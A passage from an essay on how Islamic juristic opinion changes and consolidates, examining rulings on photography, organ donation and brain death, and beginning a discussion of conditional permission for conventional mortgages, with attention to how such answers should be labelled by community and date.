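- The question drops out of new fatwa collections.
- Opponents no longer teach the contrary ruling or issue it when people ask.

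The last sign matters most. Seminaries may go on disputing a question after a council has resolved it, and a textbook may repeat an old view because nobody has revised it. A question can also drop out of the collections because people no longer care what a mufti thinks, which would not show agreement. A missing council resolution is less serious, since few councils would spend a session on a product as settled as toilet paper.

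These signs exclude camera ownership because the use of photographs is an unreliable guide to the law on them. In January 1909 Arthur Wavell, a British officer on the pilgrimage in disguise, bought photographs in a bookshop near the great mosque in Mecca. Spahic's *Modernity, Photography and the Hajj* tells this story and describes the danger of taking such pictures. Bedouin tribesmen accused Muhammad al-Sa'udi, an Egyptian official who photographed the pilgrimage in 1904 and 1908, of stealing people's souls, and others took him for a spy. Photographs were on open sale in Mecca while the law on them was still unsettled, so anyone who went by sales would have dated the permission too early. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a mufti who forbids photography may carry a passport with his picture in it because his ruling makes an exception for documents.

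### Whether a camera makes an image

The dispute starts from hadiths, reports of what Muhammad said and did. In a famous one, his wife Aisha buys a cushion with pictures on it, and he stops at the door and refuses to come in. He tells her that the makers of these pictures will suffer on the Day of Resurrection and be told to give life to what they created. Badhib explains in *What Is the Ruling on Photography in Islam?* that jurists apply this to pictures of living creatures, but not to pictures of plants or objects. They also treat a picture that people walk on differently from one that decorates a wall.

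Other hadiths are less strict. In one, Zayd ibn Khalid passes on the saying that angels don't enter a house with a picture in it, but people who visit him when he is sick notice a curtain with pictures in his house. One visitor asks another about this and learns that Zayd had also passed on an exception for a marking on cloth. Long before the camera, some scholars took the ban to cover only statues, while others applied it to flat pictures too.

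The best-known argument for allowing photography comes from Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i, mufti of Egypt from 1914 to 1921. The University of El Oued in Algeria has reissued his treatise, *الجواب الشّافي في إباحة التصوير الفوتغرافي* (2025) (roughly, "the satisfying answer on allowing photography"). A young Moroccan student had asked him whether photography was allowed and, if so, how it differed from drawing by hand. According to his editor, al-Muti'i was among the fiercest opponents of the reform movement led by Muhammad Abduh, an earlier mufti of Egypt who also allowed photography and posed for photographs himself.

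In the passage that later jurists usually quote, al-Muti'i argues that a forbidden picture is one whose object is not present and which the artist originates to imitate God's creatures. A camera only captures the image of a real object that is already present, so the ban doesn't cover photographs. Salim Baghithan, a mufti of Tarim in Yemen who died in the 1960s, argued similarly that a photographer essentially captures the shadow of a creature God made and doesn't create one himself.

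This argument would also permit a portrait painted from life, since the painter copies something real and present. But jurists who forbid drawings of living things forbid that portrait too, so the presence of the object can't be what makes the photograph lawful. A defender of al-Muti'i has to say that the painter originates every line, while light forms the photograph. That distinction is reasonable, but it makes the defense depend entirely on how the picture is made, which is what al-Muti'i's opponents attack.

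Rashid Rida instead judged images by their purpose. According to Le Mans University's *Scholars of Islamic law and images as from the 19th century*, he held that images are lawful only when they are useful and necessary, above all in education but also in security and defence. This avoids the puzzle about shadows, but "useful" and "necessary" are very different standards. A family portrait is useful but hardly necessary, while a passport photograph is necessary for travel. A jurist who reads Rida's test strictly ends up close to those who forbid photography but allow exceptions. Accepting the test also means accepting that a benefit can justify a picture in ordinary life. Someone who thinks the hadiths forbid the picture itself would allow one only in cases of real need.

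Yusuf al-Qaradawi, an Egyptian scholar based in Qatar, did more than anyone to spread the permission among ordinary Muslims, through his 1960 book *The Lawful and the Prohibited in Islam*. In his view, photographs are basically permissible unless they show a forbidden subject, such as idols, the leaders of unbelievers, or actors and entertainers whom he considered immoral. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid many of the photographs in an ordinary newspaper, so "Qaradawi allows photography" is a poor summary of his position.

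Qaradawi wrote that no Muslim would disagree about forbidding photographs of forbidden subjects. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the subject is the only thing that matters. Someone who thinks every photograph of a person is a forbidden image can accept Qaradawi's whole list and still forbid ordinary family photographs. Qaradawi relied on al-Muti'i's shadow argument to answer this position, so if that argument fails, Qaradawi's rule loses its main support.

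### Al-Albani's reply

The most quoted reply comes from Muhammad Nasiruddin al-Albani, a hadith scholar who died in 1999. In *Ruling on Photographs Taken by a Camera*, he asks who captures the shadow, and answers that a human being does. In *The Islamic Ruling Concerning Photography, Conversation With Shaykh Naasiruddeen Al-Albaanee*, he argues at greater length that a photograph is also a picture made by hand, because people designed the camera with their hands and a hand has to point it and press the button. He says he once asked an opponent about a machine that makes finished statues at the push of a button. By his account, the man agreed that the statues would be forbidden, but couldn't explain why the camera was different.

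Al-Albani compares his opponents to literalists who forbid a man to urinate into standing water but let him urinate into a pot and empty it into the water. The comparison illustrates his point that a ban on a result should cover every way of producing it.

Al-Albani's statue machine proves less than he thought. His opponent already agreed that statues are forbidden, so a machine for making them doesn't settle whether photographs belong with the forbidden pictures, which is what the two men disagreed about. His point about the hand also has a problem, since people make mirrors by hand and hold them up to their faces. When someone in the audience brought up mirrors, al-Albani replied that a mirror's image isn't permanent and would become a picture if someone captured and fixed it. By his own account, then, a photograph is forbidden because its image lasts.

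His better argument is about imitation. He says a painter may miss a strand of hair but a camera records every detail, so a photograph imitates God's creation more closely than any painting. He and al-Muti'i mean different things by "imitate". For al-Albani, it means producing a likeness of creation, so a more accurate likeness is a worse offence. For al-Muti'i, it means playing the creator by originating a form, which a photographer doesn't do. The command to "give life" to the pictures fits al-Muti'i's reading fairly well, because it is meant to mock someone who claimed to create. But the men who decorated Aisha's cushion presumably made no such claim, and they were still condemned. An honest jurist could accept either reading, and knowing more about cameras doesn't help to choose between them.

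Al-Albani had a second reason, which doesn't depend on imitation. In the Islamic account, Noah's people made statues to remember five righteous men, and later generations worshipped the statues. A ban on images is meant to prevent this from happening again. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will anyone heed an Indian fatwa against photography?* quotes the Indian scholar Zafarul-Islam Khan, who objects that nobody worships photographs. Al-Albani could reply that Noah's people didn't intend to worship statues either, and that the danger took generations to appear. If the danger can take that long to appear, it is hard to see what evidence would satisfy him.

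### The picture on a screen

Film photography left a visible image on a negative or a print. A digital camera measures the light that falls on each point of a sensor and stores the measurements as numbers, so nothing on the memory card looks like the person photographed. When someone opens the file, the phone lights up its screen according to those numbers, and the image stays visible only while the file is open.

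Some jurists concluded that a screen image has no fixed form and so is not a picture in the sense of the hadiths, at least until somebody prints it. They can treat it like a reflection in a mirror, which even al-Albani had excused because it doesn't last. This argument doesn't depend on al-Muti'i's claim about shadows, and a jurist who forbids every printed photograph can accept it.

He would not have accepted the conclusion. When asked about moving pictures on television, he saw no difference between them and still photographs. A Deobandi booklet from South Africa, Madrasah Ta'leemuddeen's *Photography & Modern Challenges* (2012), gives four grounds for treating a digital photograph as a picture: it strongly resembles one; it is a more advanced form of drawing; the camera captures, stores and displays it; and it resembles God's creation. The booklet also draws on earlier Deobandi muftis,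 including Muhammad Shafi.

The argument depends on the ground about storage, because resemblance alone would also condemn mirrors. The light on a screen vanishes, but the file can bring back the same face ten years later, which a mirror can't do. A cinema film also shows only passing light on a wall, and few people would call it a reflection. So "fixed" has to mean either that the visible light stays put, which seems an odd thing for the law to depend on, or that the same likeness can return on demand, in which case a phone photograph is fixed. The argument that an image is only a reflection is much stronger for a live video call that nobody records.

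In one of the booklet's forewords, Muhammad Ilyas Patel argues from caution instead. He writes that almost all laymen see a digital photograph as the same thing as any other picture, and that the scholarly debate about the difference is far beyond them. Because the warnings are so severe, he wants the highest level of caution. This is advice for people who don't know the answer, so it doesn't show that a digital photograph is forbidden.

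Digital cameras also divided people who had agreed about film. IslamQA carries an answer from the muftis of Darul Uloom Waqf Deoband, a seminary separate from the better-known Darul Uloom Deoband in the same town. They report that some scholars forbid photographs and videos, while others hold that today's digital photography is not the forbidden kind. The muftis conclude that it is better to avoid all of it and that Muslims should not use it to spread their religion. A mufti who permits digital photography may still forbid a framed print of a picture he would allow on a phone.

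### Deoband in 2013 and since

In 2013 an engineering graduate asked the older seminary, Darul Uloom Deoband, whether he could take up photography. Its muftis told him that photography is unlawful and a sin, and allowed it only for an identity card or passport. Critical Muslim also quotes their advice to look for a job that suited his engineering course. Abul Qasim Nomani, the head of the seminary, defended the ruling to news agencies. When reporters reminded him that the Saudi authorities allow cameras in Mecca and Medina, he said the Saudis were wrong and would have to answer to God for it.

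The identity card is an exception, like the one for the bedridden patient in the prayer-mat example. People have needed passports for a long time and the rule has not changed, so the exception is not a first step towards permission.

Many Indian Muslims scorned the fatwa. Maidul Islam, a researcher writing a book on Indian Muslims, called it ridiculous and told the Monitor that most Muslims don't care about such rulings. Abdul Aziz of Jamaat-e-Islami Hind, a large Muslim organisation, said that without cameras people would be practically blind to what goes on in the world. Khalid Rasheed Firangi Mahali, a prominent cleric in Lucknow, pointed to the live broadcasts of the pilgrimage and to preachers who use video. These are informed opinions rather than survey results, but they are very likely right about what ordinary Muslims do with their phones. They are very weak evidence of Deoband's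 doctrine, because none of the three spoke for the seminary.

The seminary itself did not change its position. In October 2017 it ruled that Muslims may not post photographs of themselves or their families on social media, according to Firstpost's *Darul Uloom Deoband issues fatwa, prohibits Muslims from posting family photographs*. In SabrangIndia's *No photos on Facebook*, Tariq Qasmi, a Deoband mufti, explains that since taking pictures unnecessarily is not allowed, posting them can't be either. He was applying the old ban to a new practice, and he evidently didn't think phones had changed anything.

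Nomani was still in charge in October 2026, according to *दारुल उलूम के नाम से* (2026), a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. The seminary had just disowned every social-media account run in its name and told people to rely on its official websites. It has apparently not withdrawn its 2013 ruling, so the best available answer for Deoband in 2026 is still that photography is forbidden except where needed.

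A month earlier, Ishaq Gora, a cleric in the town, gave a different argument in Amar Ujala's *पर्दा सिर्फ नकाब तक नहीं* (2026). He urged women to think of modesty when they share pictures online, arguing that it makes little sense to veil a face in the street and then show it to thousands of strangers. He doesn't mention the ban on images, and his argument would hold even if al-Muti'i was right about the camera. Gora heads his own association and was giving advice, not issuing a ruling for the seminary.

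### The Saudi scholars

Saudi practice also differs from Saudi doctrine. In *Are selfies permissible in Islam?*, Tashkandi (2017) recalls a television interview from May 2016 in which a viewer asked about taking a selfie with a cat. The scholar replied that photography is permissible only when necessary and that nobody should take photographs with cats, dogs or wolves. Tashkandi thought an earlier generation might have accepted this answer but today's would not. He also noticed that many scholars now take and post selfies.

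Tashkandi doesn't name the scholar, but newspapers that covered the interview identified him as Saleh al-Fawzan. On October 22, 2025, King Salman made al-Fawzan grand mufti, and he also became chairman of the Council of Senior Scholars and head of the committee that issues official fatwas (Saudi Gazette, *Sheikh Saleh Al-Fawzan named Grand Mufti of Saudi Arabia*, 2025). Al-Fawzan, who gave the answer about the cat, now leads the senior scholars to whom Tashkandi had wanted to leave all fatwas, partly to prevent answers like that one.

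Al-Fawzan gave his view in one television reply, not a council resolution, and he may have softened it since. He doesn't avoid cameras altogether. Newsday (2025) illustrated the news of his appointment with a frame from Saudi state television, filmed five months after the interview about the cat. He may count religious broadcasting as a necessity, which his own rule would allow. The Saudi state allows photography, although its highest religious official is on record as allowing it only when necessary.

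### How far the permission has consolidated

Spahic calls the permission the mainstream position, and Zafarul-Islam Khan attributes it to the majority of modern scholars. The Le Mans page reports near-unanimity, which can't be right while Deoband and al-Fawzan still reject the permission. But all three sources agree that the permitting side is larger, and no opponent claims to speak for most jurists today. Al-Albani claims that some Islamic magazines later retracted the Cairo permission they had published. If so, the permission lost support for a time before it spread again.

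Council resolutions don't play much part in the success of the permissive view. When the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia allows photographs taken for a good purpose, it relies on three individual jurists: al-Muti'i, Qaradawi and the Egyptian preacher al-Sha'rawi. Official websites can also mislead. *The Ruling of Sharia on Photography* (2012), from Jordan's Iftaa' Department, is an old fatwa by Nuh al-Quda, a former mufti of Jordan, and a note explains that it isn't necessarily the department's view. Al-Quda wrote that most scholars at first treated photographs like drawings, and that the case for permission has some merit but doesn't outweigh theirs. He then advised only that a pious person should avoid harmless photographs. Badhib quotes that advice without the sentences before it, which makes al-Quda's position seem milder than it was.

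Teaching texts lean towards permission but leave the question open. Akkash's *التصوير المعاصر أحكامه وضوابطه الشرعية*, a handbook of rules for modern imaging, calls it a religious necessity for Muslims to enter the media. The Algerian edition of al-Muti'i is meant for students, and its preface warns them that many contemporaries still dispute the matter. Among those who prohibit photography, a senior teacher of hadith wrote the South African booklet and a hadith teacher at Deoband wrote one of its forewords, so students still learn the prohibition from people who believe it.

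The question of whether photography is permitted also still appears in fatwa collections. Digital cameras and social media gave people new reasons to ask it, and the muftis who forbid photographs still answer it. By the most important sign, then, consolidation has failed, although permission clearly dominates among Sunni jurists as a whole. Within Deoband, prohibition dominates, and nothing suggests that this is about to change.

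Whether this also counts as a standing disagreement depends on how the two sides treat each other. Al-Albani refused to call his opponents astray so long as they followed the Qur'an and the hadiths, and supposed that they had reasoned honestly but reached the wrong answer. Al-Sa'idan, in his Arabic treatise on photography, *حكم التصوير الفوتوغرافي*, prays for the scholars who allow it and expects God to reward their effort. Nomani's remark about the Saudis was much less forgiving. A fair answer to a general question about Islam is therefore "Most jurists allow photographs, with conditions on the subject and purpose, but some still forbid them except where necessary." The same answer would be wrong for a question about Deoband, because a model that reported the majority view would be giving the student permission that his own muftis had refused.

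## Opinion that settles in some communities and not in others: organ donation

Councils in Singapore and Jeddah have allowed Muslims to donate organs for decades, while many British scholars of South Asian background still tell people not to. Someone who asks for the Islamic position on organ donation in June 2020 therefore can't get a single answer, even though they have given a date. They also have to say whose position they mean, and for organ donation even naming a school of law is not enough.

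### How Singapore's council changed its ruling

The Islamic Religious Council of Singapore (Muis, from its Malay name) is the state body for Muslim affairs. Its Fatwa Committee first ruled on organ donation in 1973 and has returned to the subject several times since. Muis' *Organ Transplant In Islam*, a question-and-answer booklet for the public, gives the rulings in order, with the committee's reasons.

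In 1973 the committee ruled that Muslims may not leave their kidneys to a patient in a will. It reasoned that people do not own their bodies and so have no right to give parts of them away. It also thought it knew too little about how serious kidney disease was and whether doctors could cure it another way, and it did not yet find the results of transplants reassuring.

In 1986 the committee reviewed this ruling and allowed transplants in cases of dire necessity, to save a life. It relied on a maxim of Islamic law that necessity makes the forbidden permissible. It allowed people to donate corneas in 1995, and the heart and the liver in 2003 and 2004. It also made pledging easier by accepting any two male witnesses and no longer requiring the next of kin to sign.

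Muis cites the medieval jurist al-Qarafi on laws that change with custom, then gives three more specific reasons for changing its mind. Surgeons had become much better at transplants, and jurists elsewhere had come to accept donation. The need was also urgent. When Muis wrote the booklet, more than 500 people in Singapore were waiting for an organ, and about 24 died each year while waiting.

The medical reason is a good answer to the committee's 1973 doubts about whether transplants work, but not to its point about ownership, because better surgery doesn't change who owns a person's kidneys. In 1986 the committee set that objection aside on grounds of necessity. The booklet now says that the body does belong to God, but that this is no objection, because giving an organ to someone who needs it is a good use of what God has entrusted to people. So the committee changed its view of a principle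 as well as of the facts. Its verdict has moved from forbidden to allowed in necessity, and the booklet calls pledging "highly encouraged".

Other jurists' opinions explain Muis's 1986 ruling better than its 1973 one. Muis presents its first fatwa as following the prevailing opinion of the time, but it also quotes Malaysia's National Fatwa Council, which in June 1970 had allowed surgeons to transplant eyes and hearts from the dead. According to *Three British Muftis Understanding of Organ Transplantation* (Ali, 2019), Egypt's grand mufti had supported an eye bank as early as 1959. Neither ruling covered kidneys, so the committee may have found few relevant opinions. By 1986, Kuwait's fatwa committee (1979), the senior Saudi scholars (1982) and a council in Mecca (1985) had all allowed donation.

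Cornea transplants do not save lives, but the committee allowed cornea donation in 1995 to relieve suffering. The booklet's summary permits donation after death "as long as the transplant is to save the life of the recipient". Anyone who copied that sentence into an answer key would wrongly record cornea donation as forbidden in Singapore.

The booklet's list of fatwas stops at 2004, but the committee has ruled since then. Singapore's organ donation law presumes that people consent unless they opt out. It excluded Muslims for about twenty years, so a Muslim who wanted to donate had to sign a pledge. In 2007 the committee accepted that the law could cover Muslims, and the law has covered them since August 2008. A label such as "Muis requires a signed pledge" was correct in 2004 but is now out of date.

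When Muis wrote the booklet, few Muslims in Singapore had pledged to donate their organs, and Muis attributed this mainly to uncertainty about Islamic law. The jurists had already allowed donation for years, so low donor numbers are weak evidence of the committee's position. By contrast, ordinary Muslims took photographs long before many of their jurists allowed it.

### Three academies

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy in Jeddah passed its resolution on 11 February 1988. This was too late to have influenced Singapore's 1986 change, although Muis quotes the resolution first among the fatwas that agree with Muis's own. The resolution allows surgeons to take an organ from a dead person if the recipient's life or a basic bodily function depends on it. The donor must have consented before death, or the next of kin must consent afterwards. If the donor is unidentified or has no next of kin,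 the Muslim authorities may decide.

Ali, who lectures on Islamic studies at Cardiff University, reports that the Saudi government based its brain-death policy on the academy's resolution. By 1991 surgeons in the country had transplanted 823 kidneys, 352 of them from brain-dead donors.

Two other bodies have almost the same name as the Jeddah academy. The Islamic Fiqh Council in Mecca, which some writers also call the Islamic Fiqh Academy, allows donation after death but doesn't accept that a brain-dead patient has died. The Islamic Fiqh Academy of India lets living people donate and forbids taking organs from the dead. The statement "The Islamic Fiqh Academy allows surgeons to take a heart from a brain-dead donor" is therefore true only of the Jeddah academy.

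### The prohibition of 1967

Muhammad Shafi, the Deobandi mufti who changed his mind about the loudspeaker, forbade organ transplants in a 1967 fatwa. None of the accounts of the fatwa reports that he later reversed it. According to Maravia, a mufti who has studied how British Muslims talk about donation, Shafi gave three reasons: removing an organ mutilates a body that God made sacred; it delays the burial, which should follow soon after death; and it can lead to criminal trafficking, as Shafi argued by citing the trade in human bones in Calcutta.

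The first ground comes from old Hanafi legal manuals, which forbid people to use another person's bones, teeth or hair. They also forbid a starving man to eat human flesh, even to save his life. Opponents of transplants conclude that if necessity can't justify eating a corpse, it can't justify taking a kidney from one. If they are right, the maxim that Singapore's committee relied on in 1986 would not apply to transplants, however much surgery improved.

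Hanafi law's ban on a starving man eating a corpse is weak evidence that it also forbids removing organs, because a ban on the worst treatment of a corpse doesn't show that gentler treatment is forbidden too. If the law let him eat the corpse, it would be hard to object to a careful operation on one. Ali also doubts that the two acts are comparable, since the starving man chews and digests the flesh, while a surgeon removes an organ cleanly so that it goes on working.

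Defenders of donation also have Hanafi precedents. All the school's texts allow someone to cut open a dead woman's womb to save her child. Hanafi jurists also let a man recover valuables from the belly of someone who swallowed them and died. These cases show that the dignity of the dead can give way to another person's interests, but not that anybody may use a part of the dead person's body, which the rules about bones and hair forbid.

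Ali replies that those rules concern cosmetic improvements, such as hair extensions and false teeth. But Butt, in *Organ Donation and Transplantation in Islam*, says the older jurists often gave the example of a human bone worn as a splint, which is medical treatment. Butt is a Bradford mufti and hospital chaplain who trained at Darul Uloom Karachi, the seminary that Shafi founded. He instead defends donation by arguing that the Qur'an says human beings have dignity but does not define what violates it, so jurists have to look to the customs of decent people. He says earlier jurists saw the use of body parts as degrading, while people today see a donated organ as the ultimate gift.

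Whether Butt's defence works depends on what kind of rule protects the dignity of the body. Customs can change what the rule requires if it governs how people treat one another, but not if it is a devotional duty, like the number of bows in a prayer. The scholar Ebrahim Moosa compared Shafi's fatwa with a permissive one by an Egyptian grand mufti and traced their disagreement to this question. Medical evidence seems unlikely to settle it.

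The ground about trafficking depends on the country. Butt argues that British controls make an organ trade extremely unlikely, and that scarcity drives the trade, so more donors would reduce it. A mufti in Karachi in 1967 had less reason to think a trade unlikely. If trafficking had been Shafi's only ground, his ban might well have lapsed for Muslims who moved to Bradford, but the ground about mutilation applies anywhere.

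### Eight Hanafi positions

Abid Hussain, writing in the journal of the British Islamic Medical Association, complained that campaigners for donation hide the range of Islamic opinion and argued that most scholars want Muslims to keep to one school. Ali answered that keeping to one school doesn't help here. He listed eight positions, all held by Hanafi jurists or argued from Hanafi sources.

| Jurist or council | Receiving an organ | Donating while alive | Donating after death |
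|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar Raza Khan | Forbidden, as are blood transfusions | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Muhammad Shafi | Forbidden, but blood transfusions are allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Taqi Uthmani | Allowed in dire necessity | No verdict | No verdict |
| Islamic Fiqh Academy of India | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Butt | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed only when nobody could restart the heart |
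| Khalid Saifullah Rahmani | Allowed, and a patient in dire necessity may buy one | Allowed | Allowed |
| Rafaqat Rashid | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, including after brain death |
| Muhammad Rashid Qabbani | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

Khan was the Barelvi mufti who disapproved of loudspeakers in prayer. Taqi Uthmani is Shafi's son and the most influential living Deobandi jurist. Rahmani disagrees with the resolution of the Indian academy, though he is its president, so a label has to distinguish his opinion from the academy's.

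Qabbani, a former grand mufti of Lebanon, based his argument on medieval Hanafi works. One of these, by the twelfth-century jurist al-Kasani, treats limbs in some respects like property. Al-Kasani writes that if a man tells someone to cut off his hand, the person who does so faces no penalty. This supports the idea that consent matters, but an act can be forbidden even if it carries no penalty.

Ali concludes that a Muslim may adopt any of these positions without guilt. He lists who holds each position but not how many muftis share it, so we can't tell from his list which answer a Hanafi fatwa office would usually give. The list does show that "What does the Hanafi school hold on organ donation?" has no single agreed answer, unlike the question about toilet paper. A model that gives Shafi's ban as the school's answer is wrong about the school, even though it reports the view of one Hanafi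 accurately.

### When a donor counts as dead

A living person can give a kidney, but jurists agree that surgeons may take a heart only after the donor has died. Anyone who allows donation after death therefore has to decide when death occurs.

A ventilator can keep a patient's chest moving and his heart beating after an injury has destroyed his brain. In most countries doctors may declare him dead once the whole brain has irreversibly stopped working. British doctors test the brainstem, the lower part of the brain that controls breathing and wakefulness. These patients make good donors because blood keeps reaching their organs until the operation.

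In Islamic belief, death is when the soul leaves the body. Nobody can see this happen, so jurists have always relied on signs. The older law books mention limp feet, sunken temples and glazed eyes. Butt points out that they don't mention the heart stopping, so the rival modern view that a beating heart means life isn't in those books either.

An organisation of Muslim doctors and jurists in Kuwait accepted brain death in 1985. The Jeddah academy accepted it in 1986 and confirmed this for organ donation in 1988. Yusuf al-Qaradawi agreed, and Muis also accepts it, relying mainly on the word of doctors. The Mecca council, the Fiqh Council of North America and two former grand muftis of Egypt reject it. Most contributors to the Indian academy's 2007 discussion also rejected it.

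Muhammad Na'im Yasin, a Jordanian who was one of the first to defend brain death on Islamic grounds, argued that people can observe what the soul does even though they can't observe the soul, and that when those functions end for good, the soul has left. His side also has a precedent in the old law books, which count a man whose throat has been cut as dead for some purposes even if he is still moving. For example, if his father dies a moment after the attack, the man doesn't inherit.

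Butt starts from the rule that a person counts as alive until there is good evidence of death. In ordinary cases, a very strong presumption of death is enough. But when older jurists had a reason for doubt, as with a man struck by lightning, they waited until they were certain, if necessary until the body began to decay. Butt considers a heart that beats with the help of a ventilator a reason for doubt. He also cites critics of brain death in Western medical ethics, who observe that some brain-dead bodies heal wounds and carry pregnancies.

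In *Three British Muftis Understanding of Organ Transplantation*, Ali interviews a mufti he calls Aslam, who argues that opponents of organ donation are inconsistent. Jurists let doctors switch off a brain-dead patient's ventilator, and Aslam reasons that the lungs are the body's internal ventilator, so doctors should be allowed to remove them too. Ali suggests that switching off a machine lets the patient die, while removing an organ actively ends his life. That distinction matters only if the patient is still alive, which is the question in dispute.

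Butt also objects to taking organs soon after the heart stops. In Britain, doctors may declare death when the patient has had no pulse or breath for five minutes, and surgeons then remove the organs quickly. Butt accepts that the heart won't restart by itself after that time. But doctors can sometimes restart it, and they don't try because they have already decided that resuscitation would be wrong. Butt holds that the soul has certainly left only when nobody could restart the heart, and he forbids surgeons to take organs before then.

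By that time most organs are useless for transplant, though Ali notes that surgeons could still use corneas, skin and other tissue. Summarising Butt's fatwa as "allows donation after circulatory death" is therefore misleading, because a reader would take this to include a heart or a liver, which Butt's condition rules out in practice.

Rabbis disagree about brain death too. In November 1986 Israel's Chief Rabbinate allowed heart transplants at the Hadassah hospital in Jerusalem. It relied on a passage in the Talmud in which rescuers check for breath at the nose of a man buried under rubble, and concluded that a patient whose brainstem can no longer make him breathe is dead, even if a machine keeps his heart beating. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, the authority who had studied loudspeakers, and Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, another leading Jerusalem rabbi, forbade surgeons to take organs while the heart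 beats. In 2008 Israel's parliament passed a law on brain death with the Chief Rabbinate's support, but many strictly Orthodox Jews still follow Auerbach and Elyashiv.

### Three fatwas for Britain

NHS Blood and Transplant's *An Islamic perspective on organ donation* reports more than 100 fatwas on the subject worldwide and presents three for British Muslims. In 1995 the Muslim Law Council, led by the Egyptian-born scholar Zaki Badawi, allowed transplants and accepted brainstem death. In 2000 the European Council for Fatwa and Research, based in Dublin, endorsed the resolutions of the Mecca and Jeddah bodies. Butt published his fatwa in June 2019, after Parliament passed an opt-out law for England but before it took effect in May 2020.

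The Dublin council's fatwa doesn't quite fit British medical practice. The Jeddah resolution it quotes accepts the death of the whole brain as death, while British doctors test only the brainstem. Ali thinks the council overlooked this difference because it copied resolutions that jurists had written with other countries in mind. The council also accepted presumed consent, the point most relevant to England's new law, but gave no reasons.

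Hussain and Ali read these texts differently. Hussain concludes that both the Dublin council and Butt reject donation after brainstem death and after circulatory death. Ali agrees that Butt rejects donation after brainstem death, but thinks the council never discussed it. He reads both as permitting donation after circulatory death, with restrictions. Hussain's "no" is closer to the practical result of Butt's fatwa for someone who hopes to donate a heart, but it is wrong for someone who wants to donate corneas. A grader with only "yes" or "no" in the answer key would mark one of these two careful readings wrong, so the key should state Butt's condition.

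### Why the 1967 fatwa still counts in Britain

In a 2026 article, Maravia reports on interviews he held with thirty British South Asian Muslims between December 2021 and early 2022. Eighteen were religious scholars, ten worked in healthcare, and two had given or received a kidney. He read the transcripts closely, about 216,000 words in total, and used software to count words and themes in them.

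Eight interviewees brought up Shafi's fatwa, and the word "haram" (forbidden) occurred 119 times. Maravia concludes that the community still sees donation as forbidden by default. He thinks the fatwa has lasted because senior Deobandi scholars kept repeating it and because people value it as part of their culture. Badawi and the Dublin council had little effect because British South Asians saw them as outside their own network of scholars. The interviewees criticised people who apply Shafi's fatwa to the NHS without asking what has changed (one phrase for this was being "stuck at the haram"), but they didn't criticise Shafi himself.

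Butt came up more often, 38 times in twelve interviews, and people called his work a "game changer" and an "enabler". Maravia describes these twelve people as three quarters of the interviewees, but there were thirty interviewees, so twelve is two fifths. The praise is odd because Butt's fatwa forbids donation after brain death and, in practice, most organ donation after the heart stops. Some interviewees may have been praising a broader permission than he gave.

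These interviews are reasonable evidence of how scholars and clinicians discuss the subject, but much weaker evidence of what most British Muslims believe. Counting how often a word is used can't show whether the speaker agreed with it. The researchers also commented on one another's work, Ali on Butt's draft and Maravia on Ali's article. An earlier study points the same way, but it was Ali's own and had only three interviews.

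For that study, Ali spoke to two Deobandi muftis and one Barelvi mufti in 2016. They gave three different answers about donation after death, but agreed that British scholars are guided more by senior figures in their own tradition than by arguments. One said that the international academy "can say whatever they want", while the whole subcontinent would accept a word from Taqi Uthmani. Another said that he and many other British Deobandis would follow Uthmani at once if he permitted donation.

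Uthmani has neither confirmed his father's ban nor lifted it. When Butt studied in the fatwa department at Karachi in 1996, its standard answer was that jurists differ and that patients with organ failure may follow any established opinion. Butt found this frustratingly brief, but for the next twenty-two years he gave the same answer to others, including a close relative who needed a new heart. So Shafi's own seminary was telling patients they could choose, while Deobandi scholars in Britain, according to Ali, treated his fatwa as final.

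In 2020, a few months before England's opt-out law took effect, the British scholars' body Wifaqul Ulama issued a statement opposing it. Maravia counts 53 signatories and treats the statement as support for the view that donation is forbidden. Someone could oppose an opt-out system and still permit voluntary donation, so a label for Wifaqul Ulama should record its position on the opt-out system separately from its position on donation.

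A fair answer for a British Deobandi today is that many scholars of his tradition still follow Shafi's ban, that Uthmani has withheld judgment, and that Butt allows living donation but very little after death. "Most Muslim councils allow it" is true and may be useful to him, but it leaves out his own scholars' views. That statement would be much more useful to a Muslim in Singapore, though an answer could just give him Muis's ruling.

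## Permission that depends on circumstances: conventional mortgages

Two Muslims who follow the same council can get different answers about conventional mortgages if only one of them lives near an Islamic lender. A Muslim in Singapore and a Deobandi in Bradford, by contrast, get different answers about organ donation because they follow different scholars.

### The conditional ruling

A conditional ruling gives a verdict that depends on stated circumstances. Under the ruling "allowed if no Islamic lender serves the area," a conventional mortgage can be allowed in one town and forbidden in the next, and the verdict in either town can change when a lender opens or closes. In the notation used earlier, V(Q, F, t) is then a rule that takes in the circumstances and returns a verdict. The verdict can change several times over decades while the rule stays the same.

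The council would still give its old answer about a family as it was before the lender arrived, so this is not a reversal. Nobody has issued a new text, so the owner of an answer key gets no notice that the answer has changed. Deoband's exception for passport photographs depends on circumstances in the same way.

### Riba, necessity and need

The Qur'an forbids riba, an unjustified increase on one side of a transaction. The most serious kind is the extra money a lender charges for waiting to be repaid. Jurists also recognise a lesser kind, the unequal exchange of like goods, such as one silver coin for two. Councils of jurists have repeatedly held that bank interest is riba, and a conventional mortgage is a loan at interest.

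Two principles can relax a prohibition. *Darura*, or necessity, covers what a person can't survive without. A starving man may eat carrion, though many jurists let him eat only enough to stay alive. *Haja*, or need, covers what people can survive without, but only with hardship. Earlier jurists used need to explain why the law allows renting. A lease sells the future use of a house, and selling something that doesn't exist yet is normally invalid.

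Permission based on necessity ends when the emergency does, while permission based on need is usually permanent and open to everyone. For example, nobody has to prove hardship before signing a lease. But under one legal maxim, need can be treated as necessity, and the argument over mortgages is largely about how broadly this maxim applies.

### The Dublin ruling of October 1999

The European Council for Fatwa and Research, the Dublin body that also ruled on organ donation, was founded in 1997 with Yusuf al-Qaradawi as its first president. According to *The European Council for Fatwa and Research* (2022), it sought to become the main authority on religious law for Muslims in Europe. A majority of its members approved a ruling on mortgages at its session of 27–31 October 1999.

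Salah al-Sawi (2001) prints the ruling in full in *A Polite Reconsideration of the Fatwa Permitting Interest-Based Mortgages for Buying Homes*, the most detailed attack on it. The ruling starts by confirming that bank interest is riba and one of the gravest sins. It then urges Muslims to set up Islamic alternatives and to persuade European banks to offer acceptable contracts. Since neither was possible at the time, the Council saw no harm in an interest-based mortgage on three conditions:

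- The house is the main home of the buyer and his family.
- He has no other house that would do.
- He doesn't have enough spare wealth to buy one by other means.

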